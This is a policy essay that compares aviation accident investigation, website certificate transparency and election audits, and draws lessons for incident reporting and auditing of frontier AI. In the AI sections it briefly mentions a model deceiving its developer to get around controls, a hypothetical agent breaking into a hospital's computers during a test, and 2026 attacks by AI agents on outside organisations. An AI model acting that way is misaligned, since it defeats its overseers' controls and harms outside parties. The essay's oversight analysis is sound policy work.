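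A month earlier, on 5 January 2024, a panel covering an unused exit had blown off an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX shortly after take-off. Eight people had minor injuries. The aircraft had left Boeing's factory without four bolts that should have held the panel in place, according to the NTSB's *Annual Report to Congress 2025*. The NTSB blamed Boeing's poor training and supervision of factory workers, and found that the FAA's ineffective inspections had contributed.

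The FAA had taken back the power to issue airworthiness certificates for the MAX in 2019, so a government inspector would have signed the certificate for this aircraft. The bolts belonged behind a cabin wall, so a final inspection was unlikely to reveal that they were missing. Having the government sign the certificate instead of the company does little when neither can see the fault.

After the accident, the FAA limited MAX production to 38 aircraft a month (Aero Corner, *FAA Will Let Boeing Resume Certifying Its Own 737 MAX and 787*, 2026). It still renewed Boeing's general delegation for three years from June 2025. That September, the FAA (2025) let Boeing issue airworthiness certificates for some MAX and 787 aircraft, alternating weeks with government inspectors. The two sets of inspections found similar production quality, and in July 2026 the FAA (2026) restored Boeing's authority to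 issue these certificates for all new aircraft of both types.

Alternating weeks was a sensible test, and better than trusting Boeing's assurances. But Boeing knew that its powers depended on the result, so its inspectors may have been unusually careful. Airways (2026) points out that the decision covers individual aircraft, not design approval. A comparison of production quality is therefore weak evidence of whether Boeing would now disclose another system like MCAS.

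### Investigators who cannot regulate

The NTSB investigates every civil aviation accident in the United States and serious accidents in other kinds of transport. Congress set it up in 1967 inside the Department of Transportation, which also contains the FAA, and made it fully separate in 1974. An accident may reveal faults in the department's own rules, and an investigator inside the department would be under pressure to overlook them.

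The National Transportation Safety Board determines the probable cause of an accident, publishes its findings and recommends changes, but it can't ground an aircraft, change a safety rule or fine a manufacturer. Having no rules of its own to defend helps it criticise the FAA's candidly. The law also bars the use of its accident reports in lawsuits for damages, so companies have somewhat less to fear from helping it. The Department of Transportation must answer its recommendations in writing within 90 days but doesn't have to accept them.

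Manufacturers and airlines help the board find facts because it needs their expertise. This creates some of the same dependence as delegation, but the board writes the conclusions itself and can exclude a participant. In 2024, it cut off Boeing's access to information from the door-panel investigation after a company executive discussed the case with reporters.

The NTSB has issued more than 15,700 recommendations, and says that recipients carried out 82% of the 13,000 or so that it has closed. That is impressive for a body that cannot order anyone to act, but the figure leaves out recommendations that are still open, and the board itself decides whether a response was acceptable. In 2025 it closed 113 recommendations as acceptable and 12 as unacceptable across all kinds of transport, including 17 acceptable and 8 unacceptable in aviation.

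The collision of an Army helicopter and an airliner near Washington in January 2025, which killed 67 people, shows both the value and the limits of investigation. Investigators found 85 close calls at the airport between October 2021 and December 2024 in which a helicopter and an airliner came within 1,500 feet horizontally and 200 feet vertically of each other. These data already existed, but nobody with authority had acted on them. Versprille (2026) reported in *NTSB Cites 'Systemic' Flaws in Deadly D.C. Mid-Air Collision* that the board's chairwoman, Jennifer Homendy, blamed inaction by government agencies.

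The board made 50 recommendations. In February 2026 the NTSB (2026) publicly told Congress that a bill responding to the collision left many of them out, including one for collision-warning technology. The bill's sponsors then accepted the board's technical help and produced a revised text in March. Such persuasion takes staff, and the board's workforce fell from 445 in fiscal year 2024 to 416 by September 2025, according to the NTSB's *FY2027 Budget Submission*.

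### Confidential reports of near misses

In the autumn of 1974, a United Airlines crew misunderstood an instruction while approaching Dulles Airport near Washington and narrowly missed a mountain. United warned its own pilots, but no system existed for warning pilots at other airlines. Six weeks later, a TWA crew made the same mistake and hit the mountain, killing everyone on board.

The FAA started a reporting programme in 1975 but soon gave NASA the job of running it. The FAA recognised that pilots would not trust the body that could suspend their licences, according to *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program*, an article from the pilots' association AOPA. The Aviation Safety Reporting System opened in April 1976. The FAA funds it and protects reporters from penalties, while NASA sets its policies and handles the reports.

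NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* explains how a report moves through the system:

1. A pilot, controller, mechanic or other worker describes an incident. The form has a strip at the top for the person's name and contact details.
2. Two analysts read the report within five working days. They may telephone the reporter with questions.
3. If the hazard is still present, they send a warning without names to whoever can fix it.
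4. NASA returns the strip to the reporter as proof of filing and removes identifying details from the record.
5. Selected reports go into a public database, and NASA destroys the originals.

The proof of filing matters because, if the FAA finds out about the violation in some other way, it can still record it but will not fine the person or suspend their licence. This protection applies only if the violation was accidental and the person reported it within ten days and had no other recorded violation in the past five years. It doesn't cover crimes, accidents or incidents that reveal incompetence. This seems a good balance, because it forgives honest mistakes without letting reckless pilots avoid punishment by filing a report.

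The system received about 400 reports a month at first. It now usually receives more than 10,000, and the total has passed 2.3 million, according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026). NASA has issued more than 8,150 alerts, or about one for every 280 reports. These figures are good evidence that aviation workers trust the system, but they don't measure how often a hazard occurs, because people choose what to report. NASA also has no power to correct problems itself.

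### Who would investigate an AI accident

Proposals for an NTSB for AI go back several years but have made little progress. OODA Loop's *Is It Time for an AI NTSB* (2023) expressed surprise at how seldom the idea came up in Washington and suggested that the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue launched in 2021, might do some of the work of such a body. The Federation of American Scientists considers such catalogues too limited in scope and reliability for government use, and wants Congress to set up a national reporting system. StateScoop reports that a policy group in Utah has proposed that companies in the state's AI testing programme pledge to publish the findings of investigations.

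Brundage and colleagues want a serious incident to trigger a new review by auditors. That would be quick, because the auditors would already know the company. But an auditor that had recently approved the company's safeguards would have to investigate its own mistake. Congress separated the NTSB from the Department of Transportation to avoid this problem.

The nearest recent precedent, the Cyber Safety Review Board, is discouraging. The Department of Homeland Security created it in 2022, and it published a harsh report on Microsoft's security in 2024. In January 2025 the department dismissed all the board's members while they were investigating Chinese attacks on American telephone companies. The NTSB has a stronger legal position because Congress established it by law and the Senate confirms its members.

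An AI investigator would also lack much of what makes air accident investigation possible. A crashed airliner is hard to hide, but an AI incident may leave traces only in records on the developer's and victim's computers. Aircraft operators must preserve wreckage and records until the NTSB takes charge of them. AI developers have no comparable duty after an incident, although they may have to keep evidence if they expect a lawsuit.

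Regulators specify what flight recorders must store, but AI developers mostly decide for themselves what to log and for how long. A useful standard would cover the model's version, its instructions and permissions, every action it took, any reasoning it wrote out and any alarms from monitoring systems, and would require keeping these records long enough for investigators to retrieve them. Investigators of the Alaska Airlines accident had no cockpit audio because the recorder kept only two hours and had overwritten it.

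If the developer has kept an exact copy of the model, investigators of an AI incident can run it again in the same situation, perhaps thousands of times, and change one detail at a time. Air crash investigators can't do this with a crashed aircraft. Rerunning the model won't always reproduce the incident, because its answers vary and the websites or tools it used may have changed.

### Three states that collect reports

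California, New York and Illinois now have laws that require developers of frontier models to report "critical safety incidents". The laws use similar definitions, according to *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), a summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law in force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, with some duties starting in 2028 |
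| Normal deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Who receives reports | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security, and the attorney general |
| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Independent investigation of causes | Not required | Not required | Not required |

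California and Illinois shorten the deadline to 24 hours when an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. California also lets members of the public report incidents.

California's definition of an incident covers loss of control of a model, and theft of or tampering with its weights, if the result is death or injury. It also covers harm from a catastrophic risk, which California defines much as the FRONTIER Act does. The definition requires no harm in only one case, when a model deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

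Most near misses therefore fall outside the definition. If an AI agent broke into a hospital's computers during a test and did $10 million of damage (the threshold is $1 billion) without hurting anyone or deceiving its developer, California would probably not require a report. The definition may also exclude the 2026 attacks by AI agents on outside organisations. A similar aviation law would have required a report on the TWA crash but not on the United flight, whose lessons could have prevented the crash.

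The reports go to officials who are not specialist investigators. California's emergency office must review them, and either it or the attorney general may pass them to other parts of government. However, the Legislature exempted the reports from public records requests. In Illinois, the emergency agency administers the reporting system, issues guidance and prepares annual reports, according to BillTrack50's summary. Annual reports may reveal trends, but they are unlikely to explain why a particular safeguard failed.

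In Illinois, the developer must also report to the attorney general's office, which enforces the law (Illinois Senate Democrats, *Edly-Allen's landmark AI safety law to address catastrophic risks, increasing transparency*). Mandatory reporting needs enforcement, and aviation also requires accident reports. But a frank incident report may reveal that the developer broke its own safety rules, so its lawyers have good reason to keep the report short.

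A confidential system for reporting near misses could supplement these duties, but it could not simply copy NASA's. AI engineers don't have licences to lose, so the FAA's bargain would mean little to them. They are more likely to fear dismissal or a lawsuit over trade secrets, and would need protection from both. Removing names would also do much less to hide who wrote a report. Hundreds of pilots might have flown a particular approach to Dulles, but perhaps ten people worked on a particular safeguard at one of half a dozen AI companies, and their manager could probably guess which of them had reported it.

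## Website certificates and the public logs that expose false ones

Browser makers expect the companies that certify websites to publish every certificate they issue, including the mistaken ones. This rule was a response to a Dutch certifier's failure in 2011. California, by contrast, exempts AI incident reports from public records requests.

### What a certificate authority does

When someone opens a bank's website, an impostor who controls the network could answer in the bank's place. To prevent this, the bank's site sends the browser an encryption key, along with a certificate stating that the key belongs to that web address. A *certificate authority*, usually a private company, checks that the applicant controls the address, then signs the certificate with its own secret key and issues it. Every browser has a list of trusted authorities and accepts a certificate signed by any of them.

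A breach at any certificate authority can put every website at risk. In 2011 browsers trusted about 600 authorities, each of which could vouch for any site, according to *Operation Black Tulip*, an analysis by the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA. If each had a one in 1,000 chance of a serious breach in a given year, the chance of at least one breach was about 45%. A bank that bought its certificate from the most careful authority was still exposed to breaches at the others, so it had little reason to pay extra for care.

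### DigiNotar

DigiNotar sold certificates to the Dutch government, among others. On 1 November 2010, PricewaterhouseCoopers (2010) certified DigiNotar's management system for three years, subject to yearly surveillance audits. Just over eight months later, an intruder was issuing false certificates in the company's name.

*Black Tulip* (Hoogstraaten, Prins and colleagues, 2012), the security firm Fox-IT's report on the breach, reconstructs what happened. The intruder entered DigiNotar's web servers on 17 June 2011, reached the machines that issue certificates on 1 July and produced the first false certificate on 10 July. DigiNotar found out on 19 July, after staff repaired a broken automatic test that compared the certificates issued with the company's records. It revoked the false certificates it could find and by the end of the month believed it had contained the problem.

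DigiNotar had missed a false certificate that covered Google's sites. From 4 August, somebody used it on a massive scale to impersonate Google to people in Iran, probably exposing their emails and passwords. Many browsers asked DigiNotar's server whether the certificate was still valid. The server replied "good" more than 650,000 times, because that was the standard response for a serial number it did not recognise. The requests came from about 300,000 internet addresses, which is only a rough guide to the number of victims.

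On 28 August a Gmail user in Iran posted a certificate warning that Chrome had displayed. The warning appeared because Google had built an extra check into Chrome for certificates on Google's sites. Most other websites lacked this protection. DigiNotar revoked the false certificate the next day. The Dutch government and most browser makers withdrew their trust in the company within a week, and a court declared it bankrupt on 20 September.

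Browser makers could not block all the false certificates, because nobody had a complete list. Fox-IT identified 531, but the intruder had tampered with DigiNotar's logs, which were kept on servers the intruder controlled. Removing DigiNotar altogether threatened to halt customs clearance in the port of Rotterdam and messages between courts and lawyers, so the government arranged for Microsoft to delay the update in the Netherlands.

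### What the audits had covered

DigiNotar had passed its audits despite weak passwords, no antivirus protection and too little logging. IJzinga and Vlug (2012), in *Evaluatie PKI*, an evaluation for the Dutch government, explain how. As at PIP, auditors assessed management systems and checked the computers themselves only in occasional samples. The certificate authorities hired and paid their auditors, usually for years at a time. The regulator, OPTA, had less than a third of one full-time post for this work until 2011 and relied on the auditors' statements.

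Because the audit reports listed only departures from the standard, later readers could not tell whether PricewaterhouseCoopers had examined DigiNotar's weak defences and approved them or had never examined them. The Dutch accreditation council reviewed the auditor's accreditation during the crisis and left it in place.

OPTA ended DigiNotar's registration, partly because a single password opened all the certificate servers. DigiNotar's bankruptcy trustee objected that the audits had never flagged the servers' shared setup as a problem. OPTA replied in its *Beslissing op bezwaar beeindiging registratie Diginotar* (2012) that a security measure does not meet the standard merely because an auditor failed to criticise it. OPTA was right, but its position was awkward because it had relied on auditors' statements for years.

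The Dutch Ministry of the Interior's *Brief van de Minister van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties* (2012), a letter to parliament, promised audits that examine the actual computers and report what passed as well as what failed. The minister declined to have the government take over the auditing, arguing that this would endanger scarce expertise in Dutch companies.

A similar argument took place on the public mailing list of Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser. Schultze (2011), in *DigiNotar EV and Auditor Accountability*, asked whether Mozilla would keep accepting audits from PricewaterhouseCoopers. Lucas Adamski suggested suspending an auditor for six months after a client's breach, for a year after a second and for life after a third. Another participant, who had worked as an auditor, thought outsiders had no hope of judging an audit and should look for methods outside the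 audit process.

### Certificate Transparency

The solution that browser makers eventually adopted does not require anyone to judge an audit. Laurie, Langley and Kasper (2013), in *Certificate Transparency*, describe a system of public logs that lets anyone see what the authorities have issued. It now works roughly like this:

1. Before issuing a certificate, the authority sends its contents to several public logs, which different organisations run.
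2. Each log returns a signed and dated promise to add the entry, normally within a day.
3. The authority attaches these promises to the certificate. Chrome and Safari have rejected new certificates without them since 2018.
4. The owner of a website, or a monitoring service, searches the logs for certificates that carry the site's address.
5. An owner who finds a certificate that nobody requested asks the authority to revoke it and can alert the browser makers.

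The system depends on browsers refusing unlogged certificates in step 3. *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (Stradling, 2021) explains that this effectively forces authorities to log everything they issue. An intruder like DigiNotar's would have to log a false certificate, where the victim could see it, or have browsers reject it. The false Google certificate dated from 10 July, so Google would have had more than three weeks to spot it before the mass attack began.

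### Proving that an entry is in the log

A public log is not much use if its operator can secretly delete an embarrassing entry. The logs use *hashes* to prevent this. A hash function turns any file into a short string, here 32 bytes long, and changing a single letter of the file produces a completely different string. Nobody knows a practical way to construct two files with the same hash.

The operator hashes every certificate, joins the hashes in pairs, hashes each pair, and repeats this until one hash is left. The hashes form a *Merkle tree*, and the last hash is its root. The operator signs and publishes the root.

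Suppose a log contains eight certificates and someone wants proof that it includes number 3. The operator supplies three hashes: one for certificate 4, one for the pair 1–2 and one for the group 5–8. The person checking then works up the tree:

- Hashing certificate 3 and combining the result with the hash of certificate 4 gives the hash for the pair 3–4.
- Combining that with the hash for 1–2 gives the hash for the group 1–4.
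- Combining that with the hash for 5–8 gives the root.

If the result matches the published root, certificate 3 is in the log. *Certificate Transparency* (Laurie, 2012), an early draft of the standard, calls the supplied hashes an audit path. Each extra hash doubles the number of certificates a proof can cover, so a proof for a log with *n* entries needs about log₂(*n*) hashes. Since 2³⁰ is slightly more than a billion, a proof for a log of a billion certificates needs only 30 hashes, or 960 bytes.

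A similar short proof shows that today's tree contains all of yesterday's entries, unchanged and in the same order. Anyone who kept yesterday's root can therefore detect a deletion. A dishonest operator could still show one tree to the public and a different one to a victim, and people would discover this only by comparing the roots they received.

The logs expose false certificates but do not prevent them. An authority can still be deceived or hacked, and the false certificate works until somebody notices it and browsers stop accepting it. A large company watches the logs constantly, whereas the owner of a small shop may never have heard of them. Revoking a certificate doesn't always stop browsers from accepting it. ENISA complained in 2011 that browsers often skipped the check for revoked certificates or failed to warn users clearly when the check failed.

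### How browsers remove an authority

Browser makers can punish an authority by removing it from their lists of trusted authorities. Google found that Symantec, once one of the largest authorities, had improperly issued multiple certificates, and Chrome stopped trusting it in 2018, according to a blog post by the software company AppViewX, *How Does Google Chrome Make The Decision To Distrust A Certificate Authority*.

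In 2024, Google decided that Chrome would no longer trust Entrust as a certificate issuer. Google said that six months of publicly disclosed incident reports had shown "a pattern of concerning behaviors", as quoted in The Stack's *Google to block sites using Entrust certificates in bombshell move*. Wilkinson (2024), in *Thoughts on the Google Chrome Announcement*, wrote for Entrust that the company was disappointed but understood what had led to the decision.

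Google's *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* (2024) set a cut-off in November, after which Chrome would not trust new Entrust certificates. Certificates from before that date kept working until they expired, and website owners then had to buy new ones from another authority approved by Google. Chrome took each certificate's date from the public logs rather than the certificate, so Entrust could not have avoided the ban by backdating.

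This gradual removal largely answers ENISA's worry in 2011 that an authority as large as Comodo might be too big to fail. Comodo had about a quarter of the market and had suffered a breach like DigiNotar's a few months earlier. Prosecutors had the same worry about KPMG, but a multinational company needs months to change auditors, whereas a website can replace its certificate in minutes.

Punishing a company for what it discloses in its own incident reports could discourage others from reporting, which is the problem with how the FRONTIER Act treats a verifier that admits a mistake. Certificate authorities have less reason to hide their mistakes, because the logs make a mistaken certificate public whether or not the authority reports it, and staying silent looks worse than reporting it.

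The browser makers don't charge the authorities for a place on their lists, so they have little financial reason to be lenient. But hardly anyone oversees their decisions. Google makes the most widely used browser and also runs a certificate authority, so it can shut out a competitor. Its reasons for removing Entrust were public and well documented, but no independent body had to approve the decision.

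### Certificates that last 47 days

In April 2025 the CA/Browser Forum, in which certificate authorities and browser makers set common rules, voted to shorten the life of certificates in stages. *SC081v3 and the 47‑Day Certificate Era* (2025) gives the dates. The last column below shows how long, on average, a thief could use a website's stolen key if the theft happened at a random moment and nobody revoked the certificate.

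| Certificates issued from | Maximum life | Average time left for a thief |
|---|---|---|
| Before 15 March 2026 | 398 days | 199 days |
| 15 March 2026 | 200 days | 100 days |
| 15 March 2027 | 100 days | 50 days |
| 15 March 2029 | 47 days | 23.5 days |

The first reduction is already in force, and DigiCert, a large authority, now issues certificates for at most 199 days to stay safely within the new limit. Authorities will also have to check more often that an applicant controls a web address. *Voting Period Begins* (Wilson, 2025) sets out a reduction in how long they may rely on an earlier check, from 398 days to 10.

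A short certificate lifetime limits the damage from an error that nobody has found, which logs and sanctions cannot do, but it is a weak defence against an attacker who acts quickly. Under a 47-day limit, DigiNotar's false Google certificate would have expired around 26 August, only three days before DigiNotar revoked it.

The main benefit of the change may be indirect. Replacing certificates by hand every few weeks is impractical, so website owners will have to automate the job. Most sites should then be able to switch quickly to another authority when browsers next remove one, without the trouble the Netherlands had in 2011.

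Zacharopoulos (2025), in *Initial Vote Results on Ballot SC-081v3*, reports that 25 of the 30 authorities that voted were in favour and none were against. One that abstained, the Taiwanese authority TWCA, feared that sites unable to automate would give up encryption. AppViewX's *CA/Browser Forum and 47 Days* treats this as a serious concern because browsers show a milder warning for an unencrypted site than for one with an expired certificate.

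### What a log of AI audits would need

A rule could require auditors of AI systems to enter every opinion they issue in a public log, with its date, scope and assurance level. The technology for such a log exists. *AIREP* (2026), a proposal for recording individual AI decisions, refers to an internet standard for logging signed statements of almost any kind and issuing receipts for them.

Researchers have proposed logs for other kinds of AI record. *Atlas* (2025) would log signed descriptions of a model's training data and of each step in its training, and *Right to History* (2026) would log what AI agents do on a computer. SIGIL is probably the closest to a log of audits. It ties audits to the skill files that a language model loads and records them in a blockchain registry. *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System* (2026) mentions SIGIL but presents a narrower tool, which keeps evidence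 of an AI system's decisions locally and has no public log.

A company that holds the only copy of a log can change an old entry and recalculate every hash that depends on it, and the new version will look consistent. *Traceable, Enforceable, and Compensable Participation* (2026), which proposes a ledger of public participation in AI governance, would let an organisation keep the log itself, with the option of periodically registering it with an outside service. For an AI developer under audit, that registration should be compulsory.

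The log would also need a fixed identifier for whatever the auditor examined. A hash of the model's weights would change with even slight retraining, but the identifier would also have to cover the filters, tools and standing instructions to catch other configuration changes.

Customers who use a model over the internet never see its weights, so they cannot calculate the hash themselves. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) proposes a workaround for agencies that use AI to score funding applications. Secure hardware records which model, scoring rules and prompt the agency loaded, and signs the record. Applicants can then check, without seeing the model, that the agency used the approved version. This would make it much harder for a software company to submit one product and sell another, as PIP did.

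*AI Identity* (2026), a review of the field, describes another method, which uses a model's internal states to show that a particular model produced an answer. It also reports that no standard for sharing audit logs between organisations has been widely adopted.

Short validity periods would be harder to copy for AI audits. Website certificates can be limited to 47 days because renewal is automatic and costs almost nothing. By Brundage and colleagues' estimate, eight AI audits a year would cost at least $2.4 million, even at the lowest assurance level. Each audit could also take longer than the 47 days it was valid for. A cheaper design would renew a certificate automatically while the identifier stayed the same and the audit's assumptions still held, and require new work from the auditor if the identifier changed or an assumption no longer held. The certificate would still need a final expiry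 date, because attack methods improve even if the model stays the same.

Someone would also have to refuse AI systems that lack a logged audit, as browsers refuse certificates that haven't been logged. Cloud companies could decline to host these systems, and governments could decline to buy them. But Google, Microsoft and Amazon sell much of the world's cloud computing, and they also develop AI models or invest in the companies that do. And when a developer runs a model in its own data centre for its own staff, there is no outside host or buyer to refuse it.

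### Recognising a wrong finding

The biggest difference between websites and AI is who can recognise an error. A website's owner knows which certificates it requested, and has the most reason to complain about a false one. Google could tell that the DigiNotar certificate was false without investigating DigiNotar's security, because Google had never requested it.

If an auditor wrongly concludes that a model cannot help anyone make a biological weapon, outsiders have no list to check the finding against. The developer may know the finding is wrong but has a reason not to say so. Most of the people at risk would not know, and the false finding would stay in the log for years.

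A public log could still catch simpler problems. An auditor would recognise an opinion forged in its name, and customers could see that an audit had expired or had covered an older version. If a developer replaced a critical auditor with a less critical one, as X did in Europe, the log would show both opinions. After an incident, anyone could look up who had approved the system and what else that auditor had approved.

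Auditors could make their errors easier to spot by logging specific claims instead of general verdicts. "The safeguards are adequate" is hard for an outsider to refute. If the auditor instead states that a public chatbot refuses a defined set of requests under listed methods of attack, any competent researcher can test this and publish any counterexample they find. When a model never leaves the company, only the developer's staff and people the developer gives access to can run such tests.

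## Voting machines and audits that do not rely on the software

Nobody can recognise a wrong election result the way a website's owner can recognise a false certificate. Ballots are secret, each voter knows only their own vote, and in the United States computers usually do the counting. Laboratories there test voting machines before officials use them, and a growing number of states also check a random sample of paper ballots after the election. The paper check can detect a wrong result even if the laboratory missed a fault in the machines.

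### How voting machines get certified

Congress set up the Election Assistance Commission (EAC), an independent federal agency, in 2002. By law, the EAC must adopt guidelines for voting systems and run a programme in which accredited laboratories test machines (Hicks, 2026, in *Tally Vote Package Approving VSTL Program Manual Version 3.1*). Its commissioners adopted versions of the guidelines in 2005, 2015 and 2021, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Standards and Guidelines for Voting Systems*.

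The EAC's *Voting System Testing and Certification Program Manual* requires a manufacturer seeking certification to hire an accredited laboratory. The EAC reviews the laboratory's report. The laboratory then rebuilds the software in a secure setting, and the manufacturer supplies a tool that, according to the EAC, lets election officials confirm they are using the certified version. States don't have to take part, but most use at least some of the programme.

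The EAC took over this work in 2006 from an association of state election directors. Ciber, the largest software tester at the time, had tested most of the country's electronic voting systems, according to Drew (2007), in *U.S. Bars Lab From Testing Electronic Voting*. An assessor for the EAC visited in July 2006 and found a small branch office that did not follow its own quality procedures (Freeman (2006), in *Interim Accreditation Independent Test Authorities (ITA) Assessment Report*). Ciber had no standard tests, and for each product it either used the vendor's tests or wrote new ones. It also shared work with another laboratory, Wyle, and a comparison of their reports showed that sometimes both had skipped a test because each expected the other to run it.

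The EAC barred Ciber from approving new systems in the summer of 2006 but did not disclose this until January 2007, after the November elections. The EAC (2007) ended Ciber's application for interim accreditation in June 2007 because the company had not reported a change in key staff. It accredited Ciber under its permanent programme in October 2008.

### What a good laboratory cannot establish

A more careful laboratory would have caught more faults, but it could not have shown that none remained. Rivest and Wack (2006), in *On the notion of “software independence” in voting systems*, point out that finding every error in a large program is either impossible or extremely expensive, and that two transposed characters can let an attacker in. They mention a voting system that should have held 10,000 votes but had room for only 3,000. A test with a few hundred votes would not have revealed the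 fault, but in the election the system lost 4,400 votes, and officials had to rerun part of the election.

Confirming that a voting machine runs the certified software doesn't guarantee a correct count, because the certified software may contain errors. The software can also change after the check. Before each election, officials load a file describing the ballot onto every machine, and researchers have shown that a virus can spread this way. *They may look and look, yet not see* (2019) argues that no realistic number of election-day tests on ballot-printing machines would reliably find a fault big enough to change the outcome, because voters can interact with the machines in too many ways.

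Rivest and Wack therefore proposed instead that voting systems be *software-independent*, meaning that an unnoticed fault in the software cannot undetectably change the result. The software may still be wrong, but people must be able to find out that the result is wrong without trusting or examining the code.

A touch-screen machine that stores votes only in its memory fails this requirement, because if it records the wrong candidate, its only record of the vote matches the wrong total. A scanner that counts paper ballots passes, because people can count the same ballots by hand. Rivest and Wack call a system *strongly* software-independent if officials can also correct the result without rerunning the election. Paper ballots allow this if the law treats them as the official record.

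Certification matters less under this approach. Rivest and Wack suggested banning software-dependent machines, or at least requiring a formal proof that their software is correct, while accepting ordinary testing for other machines. *Ballot-Marking Devices (BMDs) Cannot Assure the Will of the Voters* (Appel, DeMillo and Stark, 2020) reports that version 2.0 of the federal guidelines incorporates software independence.

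### How a risk-limiting audit works

Paper records are useful only if someone checks them, but counting millions of ballots by hand is slow. In a *risk-limiting audit*, auditors examine randomly chosen ballots until they have strong evidence that the reported winner won, which usually takes only a small sample. If they never get that evidence, they count every ballot. Lindeman and Stark (2012) explain the method in *A Gentle Introduction to Risk-Limiting Audits*.

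The version called *ballot polling* needs nothing from the voting machines except the reported result. Suppose there are two candidates, the reported winner has 55% of the vote, and the law sets a risk limit of 5%:

1. Officials list how many ballots each box contains, so that every ballot has a number.
2. People roll dice in public. The result starts a random number generator, which picks the ballots to examine. Anyone who saw the dice can rerun the generator and check the selection.
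3. The auditors start with the number 1. They multiply it by 1.1 for each sampled ballot that shows a vote for the reported winner and by 0.9 for each one that shows a vote for the loser.
4. If the number reaches 20, they stop and accept the result.
5. Otherwise they keep drawing ballots. If the number falls very low, they can save time by going straight to a full hand count.

The multipliers compare the reported result with a tie. If the report is right, a random ballot is 55/50 = 1.1 times as likely to show the winner as in a tie, and 45/50 = 0.9 times as likely to show the loser. The stopping point is 1 divided by the risk limit, or 1/0.05 = 20.

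If six of the first ten ballots are for the winner, the number is 1.1⁶ × 0.9⁴, or about 1.16, which is hardly any evidence. If 330 of 600 (exactly 55%) are for the winner, it reaches 20.2. An audit of a correct report takes about 600 ballots on average, though chance can make it much shorter or longer. Stark (2022) calls this method, known as BRAVO, the simplest and most widely tried.

To see where the 5% comes from, suppose the election was a tie. Each draw is equally likely to multiply the number by 1.1 or by 0.9, so on average it leaves the number unchanged, like a gambler's money in a fair game. A gambler who starts a fair game with $1 has at most a one in 20 chance of ever reaching $20, since a better chance would make the game profitable. If the reported winner actually lost, each draw lowers the number on average, so the chance is even smaller. A wrong result therefore has at most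 a 5% chance of passing the audit, however many ballots the auditors draw and whatever caused the error. Otherwise, the auditors end up counting every ballot, and their count replaces the wrong result.

Lindeman and Stark explain that the 5% applies only when the reported result is wrong, so it is not the chance that the final result is wrong. If one in 100 reported results were wrong, for example, these audits would leave at most one in 2,000 wrong. A correct result is safe because an audit can overturn a result only through a full hand count.

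Close elections need much larger samples. With a 10% risk limit, Lindeman and Stark expect an audit to examine 120 ballots if the winner has 60% of the vote and 3,860 if the winner has 52%. Turnout has little effect on the sample size. They calculate that about 97 ballots would have been enough to confirm Barack Obama's 2008 victory in California, where 13.7 million people voted.

Some machines record how they read each ballot, so auditors can compare the sampled ballots with those records. Appel and colleagues estimate that this takes about 70 ballots for a ten-point margin at a 5% risk limit, instead of the 600 above.

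### Audits from Merced to Texas

Merced, California, elected a mayor in November 2011 by 2,231 votes to 2,037. The county's machines could not report how they had read each ballot, so the auditors scanned all 7,120 ballots and a doctoral student wrote software to interpret the images. The auditors published the software's readings before choosing any ballots. Four people then supplied two digits each to start a random number generator, which selected 198 ballots. All 198 matched the software's readings, and those readings gave the same winner as the official count, so the audit confirmed the result at a 10% risk limit.

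The student's software was uncertified, but it didn't need certification. If it had made enough mistakes to produce the wrong winner, the comparison with the paper records would probably have exposed them.

No state required risk-limiting audits in 2012. Sixteen states now use them, according to the Texas Secretary of State's office (Radcliffe, *Texas launches audit of Senate race results after Democratic sweep*, 2026). Georgia raised the number of contests it audits from two to 20 for the 2026 midterms. Its auditors examined 1,050,204 ballots with a 5% risk limit, and 99.98% of the votes they checked matched the reported results (Focal News, *Georgia's Largest-Ever Risk-Limiting Audit Confirms 2026 Midterm Results With 99.98% Match*, 2026).

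Georgia could probably have got similar evidence from far fewer than a million ballots if its auditors had sampled ballots individually. The state samples whole batches, 600 of them this time, and Lindeman and Stark point out that 100 random ballots can be almost as informative as 100 entire precincts.

Texas began its first mandatory audit in November, after a Democrat won the Senate race by 12 points. The audit uses dice so that no one can choose convenient ballots. Some conservative commentators demanded a full count instead, and one objected that "a dice roll is not an audit". With a result of 56% to 44%, ballot polling at a 5% risk limit would require checking a little over 400 ballots on average, and a full count would add very little. The critics have a stronger point when they ask whether everyone who voted was eligible, because a risk-limiting audit assumes that the ballots in the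 boxes are valid.

An audit also has to finish before the result is final, because afterward it may be too late to correct a wrong outcome. *PROVIDENCE* (2022), which presents a ballot-polling method that Rhode Island has tried, mentions that some states require the audit before they certify a result.

### When the paper is wrong

If somebody has added, removed or altered ballots, a risk-limiting audit can confirm the wrong winner. Lindeman and Stark therefore want officials to check first that the ballots stayed secure, and warn that without this check the audit "might be mere theater".

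Ballot-marking devices, which print a voter's touch-screen choices on paper for a scanner to count, raise a harder problem. Rivest and Wack counted these devices as software-independent because voters can read the printout before they cast it. Appel and colleagues object that this does not settle who detects an error or whether that person can prove it. A voter who complains that the device printed the wrong name has no evidence, since nobody else saw the screen. Officials can offer a new ballot, but they cannot tell whether the device or the voter made the mistake, or how many other voters failed to notice errors on their printouts.

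Most voters probably would not notice if a machine changed a choice on their printout. In Bernhard, McDonald and colleagues' *Can Voters Detect Malicious Manipulation of Ballot Marking Devices?*, 241 people voted in mock polling places at two Michigan libraries, on machines that changed one choice on every printout. Without prompting, 40% looked at the printout and 6.6% told a poll worker about the error. Spoken reminders after voting raised the reporting rate to 14% on average. The rate reached 73% among people who also received a list of candidates to vote for and followed it.

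The researchers acknowledge that people may be more careful in a real election. If they are not, an attacker who switched enough votes on the printouts to overturn a 1% margin would cause about one complaint for every three polling places, assuming 1,000 voters at each and a reporting rate of 6.6%. Poll workers would probably attribute the complaint to voter error, and a hand count of the printouts would then confirm the wrong winner.

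Georgia had already adopted these devices for all its voters when Bernhard and colleagues ran the experiment. For any ballots that such devices printed in 2026, the 99.98% match is good evidence that the scanners read the paper correctly, but not that the paper recorded what the voters chose.

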